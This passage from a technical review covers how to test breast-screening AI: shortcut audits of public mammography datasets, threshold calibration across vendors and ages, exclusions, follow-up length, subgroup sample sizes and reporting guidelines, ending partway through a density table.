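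The table lists the main datasets. *An Online Mammography Database with Biopsy Confirmed Types* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes how CMMD was collected, and *VinDr-Mammo* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) does the same for its Vietnamese dataset. Most other entries come from the review by Zafari and colleagues. The density figures for INbreast, CSAW-CC and OPTIMAM come from *High-resolution synthesis of high-density breast mammograms*. The INbreast figures cover only images with masses, the OPTIMAM figures cover only normal Hologic images, and the CSAW-CC figures are based on the larger Swedish collection it was drawn from. The INbreast scanner comes from *Enhancing Breast Lesion Detection in Mammograms via Transfer Learning*. A dash means that these works give no density mix.

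| Dataset | Source | Images and scanners | Density mix | Known trap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBIS-DDSM | Four US sites, 1990s | Scanned film | Mostly B | No healthy women; image size goes with the diagnosis |
| INbreast | Porto, Portugal | Digital; Siemens | A 39%, B 34%, C 20%, D 7% | Only 115 cases; public copy lacks biopsy results |
| CMMD | Two hospitals in southern China | Digital; GE, Siemens | Mostly C | One part is almost all cancers; records run in blocks by diagnosis |
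| KAU-BCMD | Saudi Arabia | Digital | — | Image size reveals the class |
| VinDr-Mammo | Two hospitals in Hanoi | Digital; Siemens, IMS, Planmed | A 0.5%, B 9.5%, C 76.5%, D 13.5% | No biopsy results; 23% of images have inverted brightness |
| EMBED | Four Emory sites, Atlanta | Digital and tomosynthesis; six scanners | — | Some skin markers go with abnormal findings |
| CSAW-CC | Stockholm region | Digital | Mostly B and C | Cancer label covers images from over two years before diagnosis |
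| OPTIMAM | UK screening centres | Digital and tomosynthesis; Hologic, Siemens, GE, Philips | A 13%, B 50%, C 27%, D 10% | File header misses many implants |
| RSNA challenge | United States and Australia | Digital | — | Published sizes disagree |

Zafari and colleagues list 1,970 examinations for the RSNA dataset, while *Mammo-AGE* gives about 11,000 women. Studies that use the dataset should state exactly which files they included.

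Some faults are visible only in the images. Zafari and colleagues found that about 28% of CBIS-DDSM images were mirrored. They detected this by comparing brightness variation in a strip at each edge, since the side with more variation contains the breast. When they mirrored random CMMD images or inverted their brightness, classifiers trained on them generally performed worse. Random errors like these only add noise, but they would become a shortcut if one class had more of them than the other. Inverted brightness in VinDr-Mammo might also identify the vendor, because IMS and Planmed files often store values that way.

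### Splitting by patient

Two images of the same woman resemble each other in ways that have nothing to do with cancer. If one is in the training set and the other in the test set, a network can do well by recognising the breast. The tester should therefore put all of a patient's images in the same set, save the list of which patients are in each, and use it for every later check.

Official splits do not always keep training and test patients separate. CBIS-DDSM has one split for masses and another for calcifications, and neither puts a patient in both the training and test sets. But Toufah and colleagues found that merging the two splits puts 31 patients in both sets. Zafari and colleagues discarded the official split for this reason.

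Identifying the patient can take some work. In KAU-BCMD, Toufah and colleagues had to infer patients from the file names, and 64 case numbers appeared under two different years. In CMMD, 97 women have labels for both breasts, and for 30 of them the two diagnoses differ. Each breast needs its own label, but all of a woman's images should go in the same split.

### Predicting the diagnosis without looking at the breast

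If a simple classifier can predict the diagnosis from the width of the image file, a neural network may find the same clue in the image. In November 2026 Toufah and colleagues used this idea to audit six public datasets. They had been preparing a benchmark of quantum and conventional models, and they expect that without the audit every model would have scored close to 1.0 on KAU-BCMD.

Their tests, which they call controls, all use the same small classifier, a set of decision trees with standard settings. They left it untuned so that nobody could accuse them of optimising it to find problems. The controls differ only in their input:

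- The geometry control uses the image's width, height, megapixels and aspect ratio, which it takes from the file header without opening the image.
- The texture control shrinks all images to one size and uses four statistics that describe sharpness, edges, spread of brightness and contrast.
- The batch control uses only the code for the part of the dataset that the record belongs to.
- The identifier-order control uses only the serial number in the patient's ID.

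None of this should reveal cancer, so each control should have an AUC of about 0.50. If a control scored above 0.60, the researchers would not train a model until the dataset had been investigated. They also tested age alone but did not apply this rule to it, because age and cancer are linked in the population too.

| Dataset | Input | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| KAU-BCMD, researchers' own copy | Geometry | 1.000 |
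| KAU-BCMD, public Kaggle copy | Geometry | 0.979 |
| KAU-BCMD, public Kaggle copy | Texture | 0.847 |
| CMMD, both parts | Geometry | 0.500 |
| CMMD, both parts | Texture | 0.628 |
| CMMD, both parts | Batch | 0.775 |
| CMMD, first part only | Geometry | 0.500 |
| CMMD, first part only | Texture | 0.581 |
| CMMD, first part only | Identifier order | 0.993 |
| CBIS-DDSM, masses and calcifications | Geometry | 0.654 |
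| CBIS-DDSM, masses and calcifications | Identifier order | 0.540 |
| VinDr-Mammo, 60% of the images | Geometry | 0.573 |
| INbreast | Geometry | 0.486 |
| M-SYNTH (simulated images) | Whole-image features | 0.507 |

In KAU-BCMD, no image in category 4 or 5 has the same dimensions as any image in category 1. In the researchers' copy, most negative images measure 2,816 by 3,584 pixels and most positive ones 467 by 578. Both classes show whole breasts, so someone probably exported or cropped them differently. The classifier scored slightly lower on the Kaggle copy because of one patient. Her four positive images are 1,282 pixels wide, between the usual positive width of 1,267 and a negative width of 1,284. When her images were not in the training data, the classifier ranked them with the negatives.

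Resizing every image to the same dimensions, which most developers do anyway, did not solve the problem. After the researchers shrank all the images to 224 by 224 pixels, texture alone still separated the classes with an AUC of 0.847. Shrinking a large image and a small one to the same size does not give them the same sharpness or compression history.

CMMD has a different fault. Its images all have the same dimensions, so the geometry control could not detect a shortcut. The dataset failed the texture control, which led the researchers to examine its two parts. Cai and colleagues had assembled the first from patients with benign or malignant tumours and the second from cancer patients whose tumours had a known molecular subtype. The label file marks 51% of the breasts in the first part as malignant and 98% in the second. Predicting malignancy only from which part a breast belongs to gives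 an AUC of 0.775.

The researchers then kept only the first part, which passed the geometry and texture controls, as their corrected dataset. Later they added the identifier-order control, which had an AUC of 0.993 on the test set. The file lists patients in long runs with the same diagnosis. When the researchers divided it into tenths by serial number, the fifth, sixth and seventh tenths contained no cancers and the last two contained almost only cancers, so a developer who used the last fifth of the file as a test set would get almost no other cases. A network given only pixels has no access to the serial number, but it could still benefit if the order follows the date and the scanner settings changed over time. The researchers did not test this.

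The result for CBIS-DDSM is weaker. The geometry AUC of 0.654 is an average over 20 random splits by patient, and the researchers decided to judge by the average after seeing the results. On the official splits, the AUC was 0.588 for masses and 0.563 for calcifications, both below the limit, although their copy had only 37 of the 284 calcification test images. The size of a scanned film may also partly reflect breast size, so geometry may carry more medical information here than in a digital dataset.

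The researchers wrote down the geometry and texture controls and the 0.60 limit before they tested CMMD, but they first ran the geometry control on KAU-BCMD without a plan. They added the batch control after CMMD had failed on texture, and the identifier-order control after its first part had passed. Their plan is dated but was never publicly registered. All three work for a company that develops mammography screening software, and two have applied for a related patent. These points matter for CBIS-DDSM but hardly affect KAU-BCMD, where anyone can check the image sizes.

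INbreast, VinDr-Mammo and M-SYNTH passed, but INbreast and VinDr-Mammo were tested only with the geometry control, and M-SYNTH only with the control in the table and a metadata check. All three could still contain other shortcuts, because a control detects only the kind of clue it was designed to find. For example, the geometry control would not have found the fault in the first part of CMMD.

### Predicting the dataset of origin

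The fourth check applies when a developer wants to combine datasets. The tester labels each image by its source instead of its diagnosis and trains a classifier to recognise the source.

In *Dataset-Origin Signatures and Shortcut Learning in Screening Mammography AI* (July 2026), Hajishafiezahramini, Hamilton and colleagues checked mammography datasets for shortcuts and tested whether extra cases help. Their local data were 5,997 examinations from the screening programme of Newfoundland and Labrador in Canada, 149 of which radiologists had marked as suspicious. They trained only a final layer on top of an unchanged network that others had already trained on mammograms. They prepared all datasets the same way, using the same display window and brightness scaling, cropping to the breast, making the background black and flipping the right breasts.

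Every negative case was local. The researchers added positive cases from CMMD, CBIS-DDSM or both, and always tested on the same held-out fifth of the local patients.

| Training data | AUC on local test images | Sensitivity at a fixed threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Local only | 0.737 | 66% |
| Local plus positives from CMMD | 0.644 | 55% |
| Local plus positives from CBIS-DDSM | 0.640 | 55% |
| Local plus positives from both | 0.620 | 53% |

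Specificity stayed between 63% and 66%, so the models with extra positive cases missed more suspicious examinations with no benefit in return. A fifth of 149 is only about 30 positive examinations, and the 95% confidence interval for the local model runs from 0.686 to 0.785. The researchers also counted each of the four views as a separate prediction, which makes their p-values (all below 0.05) too low. But all three mixtures did worse by a good margin.

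When the researchers used the same network to predict which dataset each image came from instead, it distinguished the three datasets with an average AUC of 0.9998 and correctly identified at least 98.8% of the images from each. Scaling and cropping had not removed the differences in film grain, detector noise and contrast. The researchers conclude that the outside cases had pushed the model towards recognising the source instead of the disease.

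One of their results does not fit that explanation. They also tested the mixed models on sets that included outside positive cases. Every outside image was positive, so a model that had learned to recognise outside images should have done very well, but the AUC was only about 0.65. The evidence that adding the cases did harm is therefore stronger than the evidence for why it did. The outside lesions also differ from the local ones, because they had all led to a biopsy, while the local label means only that a radiologist found something suspicious. The study used one kind of network and did not retrain its main part.

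A model's ability to recognise the source of an image is harmless in itself if the source is unrelated to the diagnosis. Every source should therefore have the same proportion of positive cases. Including some positive and some negative cases from each source is not enough, as the two parts of CMMD show. A dataset with no healthy women cannot meet this condition, so developers should not use it to add cancers to a screening dataset.

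### Looking for markers, implants and devices

Cropping to the breast removes side labels and printed text from the background, but not objects on or inside the breast. *Radio-opaque artefacts in digital mammography* (Schueppert, Glocker and Roschewitz, 2024) covers five kinds of object that block X-rays and appear bright in EMBED images. Circular skin markers show where a mole is, and triangular ones mark a lump that someone can feel. The others are breast implants, devices such as pacemakers, and the small paddles that radiographers use to press or magnify one suspicious spot.

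The researchers annotated 22,012 images by hand. They began with a random sample, then used an early version of their detector to find more images to label, including ones it was likely to misclassify. They trained a neural network on these labels, and it detected the five kinds of object with an average AUC of 0.993 on test images. They then ran it on all 398,458 images and found at least one such object in 22% of them.

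Some of the objects were strongly associated with the label. Triangular markers appeared in 8% of the images with a finding and 1% of the normal ones, and spot-compression paddles appeared in 28% and 2%. About four in five images with a paddle had a finding. Circular markers were slightly more common in normal images (10% versus 7%).

The researchers next trained one model to separate normal images from those with any finding, including benign ones, and another to grade density. They left out the images with spot compression. The table gives the AUC of the first model and the balanced accuracy of the second, which is the average of its accuracies for the four density grades.

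| Test images | Normal or finding (AUC) | Density grade (balanced accuracy) |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| Without any artefact | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| Circular marker | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| Triangular marker | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| Implant | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| Device | 0.83 | 0.70 |

With one threshold for all images, the first model flagged nearly every image that had a triangular marker, including the normal ones. Specificity also dropped for women with implants or devices. The other skin marker is also a small bright shape, but it does not go with findings and did not hurt the model's performance. This is consistent with the model having learned the triangle as a shortcut. But triangles also mark breasts with a palpable lump, which may be harder to classify, and the researchers did not erase the markers to see whether the scores changed. Implants are probably a different problem, since they hide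 tissue and are rare in the training data.

File headers are not a reliable substitute for checking the images themselves. In EMBED, the detector found 756 more spot compression images than the header tag listed. In the UK's OPTIMAM database, Goldring and colleagues found 7,134 images with an implant or a device, but only 41% of them carried the header tag for implants. Part of that gap is expected, because the tag does not cover pacemakers. The EMBED detector does not detect biopsy clips, so a tester has to search for those separately.

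### Deciding whether to stop

The limit of 0.60 is a convention, and Toufah and colleagues describe it as a screening rule, not a statistical test. With a limit of 0.55, VinDr-Mammo would have failed too, and with 0.70, CBIS-DDSM would have passed. The results for KAU-BCMD and for the two parts of CMMD together would be the same at any limit from 0.55 to 0.70.

The same AUC also means different things in small and large test sets. If a control has no information, its AUC varies around 0.5 by chance, with a standard deviation of

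√((*p* + *n* + 1) / (12 · *p* · *n*)),

where *p* is the number of positive cases and *n* the number of negative ones. A quarter of the researchers' KAU-BCMD copy would hold about 15 positive and 235 negative breasts, which gives 0.077. A useless control would then exceed 0.60 about one time in ten. The test set for the first part of CMMD had 168 malignant and 163 benign breasts, which gives 0.032. There the texture result of 0.581 passed the rule but is about two and a half standard deviations above chance, so texture probably does carry some information about the diagnosis. Toufah and colleagues suspect that it reflects breast density, which they did not test.

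A failed control is a reason to look for the cause before training anything. If the cause is confined to one part of the data, as in CMMD, the tester can remove that part and run every control again. If the classes differ throughout the dataset, as in KAU-BCMD, where three attempts to fix the problem failed, the dataset is useless for comparing the classes. Its normal images may still serve another purpose.

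Borderline results from these checks should be reported beside the finished model's own AUC. On the first part of CMMD, age alone gives an AUC of 0.674. A network that reaches 0.70 on the same data is only slightly better than age alone, so its AUC is weak evidence of its ability, even if it uses no shortcut.

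## Choosing the test sites, the cases and the length of follow-up

A dataset that passes the checks for shortcuts can still give misleading results if the women, scanners or years it covers differ from those the model will be used for. The tester has to decide which hospitals supply the images, which examinations to include and how long to follow a woman before counting her as cancer-free.

### Consecutive examinations or added cancers

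The most direct design is to test the AI on every screening examination in a region over a fixed period. *AI-integrated Screening to Replace Double Reading of Mammograms* describes a test on 272,008 consecutive mammograms from Southern Denmark, dated August 2014 to August 2018. The sample then has the same mix of cancers, ages, breast densities and scanners as the region's screening programme, so the tester can calculate the recall rate and the cancer detection rate directly. But screening finds cancer in fewer than one woman in 100, so almost all the storage and computing is used for healthy women.

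A random sample keeps the proportions of the full population and costs less to study. AIMS is a British research programme on Google's mammography AI. Its study *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) sampled 25,000 women from each of five screening services.

An enriched sample keeps most of the cancers and only some of the healthy women. Schurz, Solander and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating mismatch between calibration and target population in AI for mammography*, compared this design with a complete year of screening. They used VAI-B, a platform that collects mammograms from three Swedish regions. In 2017 these regions had 867 examinations of women with cancer and 40,022 of women without. The enriched sample kept all 867 cancer examinations and 4,334 of the others, about five for each cancer.

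Cancer is more common in the enriched sample than in the full year, which inflates the share of flagged women who have it. For a reader with a sensitivity of 54% and a specificity of 93%, that share is 61% in the enriched sample and 14% in the full year. To correct this, the researchers either copied the healthy examinations until the natural ratio of healthy to cancer examinations was restored, so that each healthy one counted about nine times, or drew repeated random samples with matching weights (weighted bootstrapping). Both methods used an eighth of the full year's images and gave almost the same results for the radiologists' decisions.

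However, copying examinations adds no information. At a specificity of 93%, the 95% confidence interval is about ±0.8 percentage points with 4,334 healthy examinations and about ±0.25 with 40,022. Software that treats the copies as new women will report too narrow an interval.

Weighting also corrects only the number of healthy women, not any differences in scanner, year or age group between them and the women with cancer.

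### Deliberately mismatched samples in the VAI-B study

Schurz and colleagues measured how much such faults matter. Their main sample included 7,790 examinations of women with cancer and 38,509 of healthy women, from January 2008 to April 2019. Three commercial systems (Lunit INSIGHT MMG, Vara and MammoScreen) scored the examinations, and the paper reports their results as AI-1, AI-2 and AI-3.

For each system, the researchers chose the threshold at which it found as many cancers as the two radiologists who originally read the images. They did this on representative data and on deliberately skewed samples, then applied each threshold from a skewed sample to the representative data or, in two cases, to the other vendor's images. Each cell in the table gives the percentage change in cancers detected, then in false positives, compared with the correct threshold.

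| Sample used to set the threshold | AI-1 | AI-2 | AI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Examination year** | | | |
| Cancers 2008–2012, healthy 2015–2019 | −3 / −13 | +1 / +6 | 0 / 0 |
| Cancers 2015–2019, healthy 2008–2012 | +19 / +130 | +17 / +87 | +19 / +102 |
| **Age** | | | |
| Only 40–49 | +19 / +130 | +36 / +232 | +32 / +201 |
| Only 50–69 | +7 / +37 | +6 / +26 | +7 / +30 |
| Only 70–74 | −2 / −11 | −9 / −23 | −8 / −26 |
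| Cancers over 55, healthy 55 or under | +4 / +19 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| Cancers 55 or under, healthy over 55 | +16 / +95 | +27 / +160 | +25 / +144 |
| **Density** | | | |
| Only A and B | +7 / +36 | +3 / +14 | +1 / +4 |
| Only C and D | +8 / +44 | +14 / +72 | +16 / +80 |
| Without D | +7 / +35 | +6 / +27 | +6 / +28 |
| **Cancer type** | | | |
| Only invasive | +8 / +42 | +9 / +41 | +9 / +38 |
| Only in situ | +3 / +12 | −4 / −9 | −2 / −5 |
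| **Vendor** | | | |
| Only Philips, applied to GE | −30 / −78 | −13 / −39 | −33 / −70 |
| Only GE, applied to Philips | +33 / +442 | +11 / +63 | +33 / +436 |
| Cancers GE, healthy Philips | +20 / +137 | +12 / +59 | +20 / +107 |
| Cancers Philips, healthy GE | −17 / −60 | −4 / −8 | −18 / −50 |

Many more healthy women than women with cancer have scores near a working threshold, so lowering the threshold slightly detects a few more cancers but adds many false positives.

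The cancers in the sample largely determine these thresholds, because the thresholds were set to find a given number of cancers. If those cancers have low scores, the threshold has to fall to catch enough of them, and more healthy women then score above it. This fits the results for examination year, where recent cancers shifted the threshold a lot and older cancers hardly shifted it. Schurz and colleagues attribute the changes mainly to the scanner models and software versions, which differed between the early and late data.

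AUC compares the scores of women with cancer and healthy women, so a difference between the two groups' scanners can make a model look better or worse than it is. All three systems had a higher AUC when the cancers came from earlier years and the healthy women from later years, and a lower AUC when the years were reversed. This can happen even if the model hasn't learned a shortcut, because its scores differ between machines. A hospital could easily introduce this bias by collecting its cancers over ten years, because they are rare, and its healthy women from only the latest year, because they are plentiful. The VAI-B platform avoids it by choosing five healthy women per cancer within each calendar year.

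Differences between vendors caused the largest distortions. The AUC rose when the cancers came from Philips machines and the healthy women from GE, and fell when the vendors were swapped, which suggests that Philips images tend to get higher scores. A threshold low enough to catch the GE cancers is then far too low for Philips images. If the correct threshold had produced 30 false positives per 1,000 healthy women, an increase of 442% would mean about 163. A threshold set on Philips images reduced AI-1's false positives on GE images by 78% but also missed 30% of the cancers it should have found. This could look like an improvement to a manager who tracked only the recall rate.

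AI-2 was much less sensitive to the vendor than the other two systems, so one product's distortion may not apply to another. All the Philips images came from one region, Östergötland, and the GE images from two others. The researchers found the women similar in age and breast density across the regions, but the radiologists, whose detection rate set the target, differed between regions. The vendor figures therefore include some difference between regions.

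Sweden invites women aged 40 to 74 for screening, and Britain invites women aged 50 to 70. A Swedish programme that set its threshold on British data would therefore get roughly the result in the row for ages 50 to 69, which is about 30% more false positives than intended.

Leaving out women with density D, about 3% of the screened population, did not significantly change the AUC of any system but raised false positives by 27% to 35%. This suggests that a threshold can be badly placed even when the AUC does not change. However, a threshold that matches the radiologists on a whole sample should lie between the thresholds for its two parts, and here both parts, A with B and C with D, gave lower thresholds than the whole for all three systems. Some other step in the procedure may lower the threshold whenever part of the data is missing. The rows where detection changed by less than about 10%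 are therefore weaker evidence than the vendor rows, where the two directions give opposite results, as expected.

### One site or several

A hospital can best find out whether a product works on its own patients by testing it on its own images. To support a claim about hospitals in general, a study needs several sites that differ from one another in the ways future sites will.

The five services in AIMS used Hologic machines for 71% of the women, Siemens for 22% and GE for 7%, and followed three different reading procedures. AIMS included equal numbers of women from each service, with 349 to 455 cancers per service, so precision was similar across services. But one service used only Siemens machines and supplied about nine in ten of all the Siemens examinations, so the researchers cannot separate the effect of the machine from that of the service.

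The number of sites also limits what a confidence interval can cover. Kelly and colleagues analysed 115,973 women, which makes the overall estimates precise, but these women came from five services. An interval calculated over women shows how the result might vary with other women from the same services, but not how far a sixth service might fall outside the range of the first five.

A developer with data from several sites can simulate testing at a new one by leaving out one site at a time. With five sites, the developer trains on four, chooses all settings and the threshold without using data from the fifth, tests on the fifth, and repeats this until each site has been left out once. The five results should be reported separately, because an average can hide poor performance at one site. They come from five slightly different models, each trained on less data than the final one, so they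 measure how well the development method transfers to new sites.

Leaving out one scanner at a time works the same way, with the images grouped by vendor or model. The two tests differ only if some sites share a scanner type or some sites use more than one. In VAI-B, leaving out Östergötland removes every Philips image, so it would be the same test as leaving out Philips. Leaving out Västmanland would test a new region with a familiar vendor, because GE images from Södermanland would stay in the training data. A buyer cannot retrain a finished product, but can still set its threshold on some sites and test it on the others, as Schurz and colleagues did with the two vendors.

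Many mammogram collections are too uniform for testing AI across scanners and hospitals. *Current state of mammography-based artificial intelligence for future breast cancer risk prediction* (2026) reviews 41 studies of a related task, predicting cancers that develop later. Of these, 25 used Hologic equipment, 17 took place in the United States, and all were retrospective.

### Examinations that the AI cannot read

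Most published results describe only the examinations that the AI could process. *Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system* covers more than a million Norwegian examinations, but only those with exactly four images, because the system could not process any others.

The share of women the AI cannot assess is often larger than the 7.6% without exactly four images whom Goldring and colleagues counted in British data. In the AIMS companion study, *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026) studied 50,000 women from two London centres. The AI's own criteria excluded 8.7% of them, for implants, for more or fewer than four images, or because the images had to be repeated. The excluded women did not differ significantly from the others in age, ethnicity, deprivation or scanner vendor, so leaving them out probably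 had little effect on the accuracy figures. But they still need two human readers, so replacing one reader with AI reduced the number of human readings by 46% rather than half.

*Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* reports on GEMINI, a study of 17,421 women who attended screening in Aberdeen in 2023. The AI's criteria left 1,260 examinations unread, or 10.4% of those that reached it. A computing error kept another 4,992 from reaching the AI. The researchers checked whether these 4,992 were unusual and found nearly the same recall rate (4.2% against 4.4%) and cancer detection rate. Testers can make the same comparison for any group of examinations missing from a study.

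Exclusions are a serious problem when they depend on which scanner was used. *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices* describes a study in the Swiss canton of St. Gallen that began with 28,016 examinations. One site used a machine that the AI could not handle until September 2023, so the researchers removed all 4,256 examinations from that site, 15% of the total. Another 485 failed for technical reasons. The study therefore could not measure how the AI performs on that machine, which is what a hospital that owns one would most want to know.

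Comparisons between products can hide failures too. Schurz and colleagues kept only examinations that all three systems had scored, so a system that often failed would not look any worse. *Performance of breast cancer risk prediction algorithms across mammography systems* reports failures separately. The British study excluded 17.0% of its 136,901 mammograms, mostly for non-standard views. The four algorithms initially failed on 0.99%, 0.01%, 0.00% and 0.30% of the rest, and some images needed changes to their file headers before the algorithms could process them, which a programme would have to make every day. A useful test report therefore counts the unread examinations by site and scanner, with the reason for each.

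### How long to follow the women

A mammogram counts as a cancer case if the woman is diagnosed with breast cancer within a chosen period after it. Schurz and colleagues varied that period and recalculated the sensitivity of the original radiologists, always at a specificity of 93%.

| Follow-up | Radiologists' sensitivity |
|---|---|
| 12 months | 93% |
| 24 months | 73% |
| 36 months | 54% |
| 48 months | 33% |

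The radiologists' decisions were the same in every row, and only the definition of a cancer case changed. Most diagnoses within 12 months happen because a radiologist recalled the woman after the examination and a biopsy confirmed the cancer, so the readers get credit for nearly all of these cancers. A cancer that only the AI would have flagged usually stays undiagnosed for longer, so with short follow-up the woman counts as healthy and the AI's correct alarm counts as a false positive.

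Longer follow-up adds interval cancers, and then cancers found at the next screen. Swedish women in the study had a median of 24 months between screens, so a 36-month window also counts as cancer cases many examinations from the screening round before the cancer was found. The radiologists had read almost all of those examinations as normal, which lowers their sensitivity.

The choice of cases and length of follow-up can reverse the result of a comparison. Warren and colleagues followed women for 39 months, slightly longer than the three-year British screening interval, and counted 723 cancers: 352 found at the screen, 136 interval cancers and 235 found at the next screen. They compared two human readers with one human reader plus the AI, and counted a cancer as found if either reader in the pair flagged it.

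| Cancers counted | Two human readers | Human reader and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Found at the screen | 100% | 99.1% |
| Interval cancers | 15.4% | 32.4% |
| Found at the next screen | 12.8% | 34.0% |
| All | 55.7% | 65.4% |

The human readers' 100% is true by definition, because every cancer found at the screen was flagged by a human reader. No AI could beat them if only those cancers were counted. When all 723 cancers were counted, the pair with the AI was ahead by almost ten points. That advantage mostly disappeared when other readers reviewed the flagged cases and overruled many of the AI's alarms, which left overall sensitivities of 48.0% and 49.2%.

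Schurz and colleagues recommend 36 months of follow-up as the shortest period that isn't biased towards the radiologists, because all three AI systems had caught up with the radiologists by then. This reasoning is partly circular, since equal scores show that the test is unbiased only if the AI and the radiologists really are equally good. The safer argument for long follow-up is that it includes cancers whose discovery did not depend on the readers being tested. Schurz and colleagues also suspect that short follow-up largely explains why an earlier review by Freeman and colleagues found 94% of AI systems less accurate than radiologists.

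Long follow-up can also make the AI look better than it is. Some cancers diagnosed three years later were not yet visible at the original screen, but an alarm about a harmless spot in the same woman would still count as a success. Warren and colleagues therefore checked the location. On its own, the AI flagged 27% of the women with interval cancers and 29% of those with cancers found at the next screen, but it marked the right place in only 16% and 15%, respectively. A test with long follow-up should report whether the AI marked the right place and give separate results for the three groups of cancers.

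Waiting for outcomes also means testing on older images. Schurz and colleagues had mammograms up to 2021 but could not use any after April 2019, because the women had not yet been followed for three years. In AIMS, the retrospective sample included 77,840 women examined on Hologic's older Lorad Selenia and only 4,692 on its newer Selenia Dimensions. The researchers also had to search the years 2011 to 2018 for some interval cancers, because local records for the main year were incomplete. This created a mild form of the mismatch in years that VAI-B tested, affecting only some of the 336 interval cancers in the sample.

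Studies with different lengths of follow-up cannot be ranked together. The systematic review *Frequency and characteristics of errors by artificial intelligence (AI)* includes six studies that reported error rates or sensitivity and specificity. Two counted only cancers found at screening, one followed women for 12 months, and three followed them for 24 months.

### Margins and subgroups fixed in advance

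A test needs a definition of "good enough" before anyone sees the results. Before their study, Kelly and colleagues set a non-inferiority margin of five percentage points and chose the first human reader as the main comparison, so nobody could later pick the reader who made the AI look best. The AI passed if the whole 95% confidence interval for the difference in sensitivity (AI minus first reader) lay above −5 points, and the same rule applied to specificity.

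The same margin is much looser for specificity than for sensitivity. In the companion study, two human readers had a specificity of 96.5% after review, so 3.5% of healthy women were false positives. A loss of five points would more than double that to 8.5% and could still fall within the margin. Warren and colleagues acknowledge that the study could have used a smaller margin for specificity because healthy women are so numerous.

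In small subgroups, whether the AI passes a test with a fixed margin depends mostly on sample size. In the five-service study, the AI failed the sensitivity test among women of mixed ethnicity with a difference of −4.8 points, or one cancer out of 21. In one deprivation band, the AI was 7 points better than the human reader but still failed because the interval ran from −10 to +24. In the companion study, the pair that included the AI did 5.7 points worse on Siemens images, or two cancers out of 35. In that study, 25 of the 29 subgroups had fewer than 300 cancers.

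Choosing subgroups in advance limits the number of chance findings. Among 29 independent comparisons at the usual 5% level, one or two would look significant even if the AI performed equally well in every subgroup. Density, age, vendor and scanner model are obvious choices for mammography. Goldring and colleagues add breast thickness, image-processing version and images with poor positioning.

### How many cancers a subgroup needs

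To estimate a sensitivity *p* to within ±*d* with 95% confidence, a tester needs about

*n* = 1.96² · *p* · (1 − *p*) / *d*²

cancers. The number of healthy women does not enter the formula.

*Assessing the Effect of Breast Density on Screening Performance* (Mistry, Walton and colleagues, 2026) covers 564,681 screens in New South Wales. Women with density D, the rarest grade, had 144 cancers, of which screening found 76, a sensitivity of 53%. The formula for estimating a sensitivity near 53% to within ten points gives 1.96² × 0.53 × 0.47 / 0.10², or 96 cancers. With one such cancer in about 3,900 screens, that requires roughly 376,000 screens, about a year's work for the state's programme. Halving the margin to five points quadruples the requirement to 383 cancers and 1.5 million screens.

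The number of screens needed depends heavily on the population and on how density is graded. *A comparison of tumour characteristics of screen-detected and interval cancers* reports 121 cancers in the densest grade among 55,010 British women, more than eight times as many per screen. At that rate, 96 cancers would need about 44,000 screens. The longer British screening interval leaves more time for interval cancers, but differences in grading probably also contribute to a gap this large. In New South Wales, software placed 2.9% of women in grade D. A tester should therefore take the cancer rate from the programme and the density grading method that the test will use.

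Kelly and colleagues suggest 150 to 200 screen-detected cancers per subgroup to estimate sensitivity with a precision of ±5 percentage points. By the formula, this is enough if sensitivity is about 85% to 90%, which is possible when only screen-detected cancers are counted. But the AI's 39-month sensitivity in their study was 54%, and estimating that with the same precision would take about 380 cancers. They equate 150 to 200 cancers with 10,000 to 15,000 examinations, but at the rate in their data (876 screen-detected cancers among 115,973 women), finding that many would take 20,000 to 26,000 examinations.

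Enrichment makes such tests affordable by reducing computing, storage and image transfer. With five healthy women for each cancer, the AI needs to process only 576 examinations to cover the 96 cancers in grade D. The programme must still screen about 376,000 women to find those cancers, so a tester with too few cancers has to add years or sites and match the healthy women to them.

Enriching a test set with cancers from a different source also changes the mix of cancers. Clinics for women with symptoms supply larger and more obvious tumours than screening does, which raises the AI's sensitivity. The best test set therefore contains every cancer from one screening programme, including interval cancers, and a random sample of healthy women from the same sites and years.

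### What reporting guidelines ask for

Reporting guidelines list what a published study should disclose. CLAIM, the checklist for AI in medical imaging, has 44 items in its 2024 version, which Tejani, Klontzas and Gatti (2024), in *Checklist for Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging (CLAIM)*, set out after two rounds of surveys with an expert panel. Several bear directly on the choice of test data:

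- where and when the examinations took place, and whether the researchers chose them consecutively, at random or for convenience
- the scanner manufacturer and the settings needed to reproduce the images
- the size of the test set and how the researchers decided on it
- a test on data from outside the development sites, or a justification for not having one
- how many examinations each criterion excluded, preferably in a flowchart
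- performance in demographic subgroups, and the groups for which the model works best and worst

CLAIM uses "external testing" for what many papers call external validation, because "validation" can also mean tuning a model during development. The checklist includes the manufacturer but does not explicitly require separate results for each scanner or software version. A mammography study could therefore follow it without comparing them, although this comparison showed the largest distortions in VAI-B.

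STARD-AI, published in 2025, extends the older STARD guideline for studies of diagnostic accuracy to AI. According to *Artificial Intelligence Reporting Guidelines in Dentomaxillofacial Radiology*, a guide for dental imaging, it puts more emphasis on data sources, labelling and preparation, evaluation on outside data, and fairness. *Mapping and Quality Appraisal of Artificial Intelligence Preferential Reporting Checklists, Items, Guidelines* criticises STARD-AI for its length and lack of detailed instructions for authors. Both guidelines cover what a study reports, so a study can fully describe a mismatched sample and still have a misleading threshold.

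## Measuring performance by breast density

Testers should expect a classifier to do worse in dense breasts, because masking removes information from the image itself. The test has to measure how much worse the classifier does, and whether radiologists' performance drops as much on the same women.

### How well screening works at each density

Mistry and colleagues linked New South Wales screening records from 2016 and 2017 to the state's cancer registry so they could count the cancers that screening missed. They classed a cancer as screen-detected if the programme found it, and as an interval cancer if the woman was diagnosed elsewhere within 24 months.

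| Density grade | Women | Cancers | Found at screening | Sensitivity (95% confidence interval) | Interval cancers per 1,000 women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 99,658 | 482 | 425 | 88.2% (85.0–90.8) | 0.6 |
| B | 261,975 | 2,235 | 1,857 | 83.1% (81.5–84.6) | 1.4 |
| C | 186,894 | 1,897 | 1,398 | 73.7% (71.7–75.6) | 2.7 |
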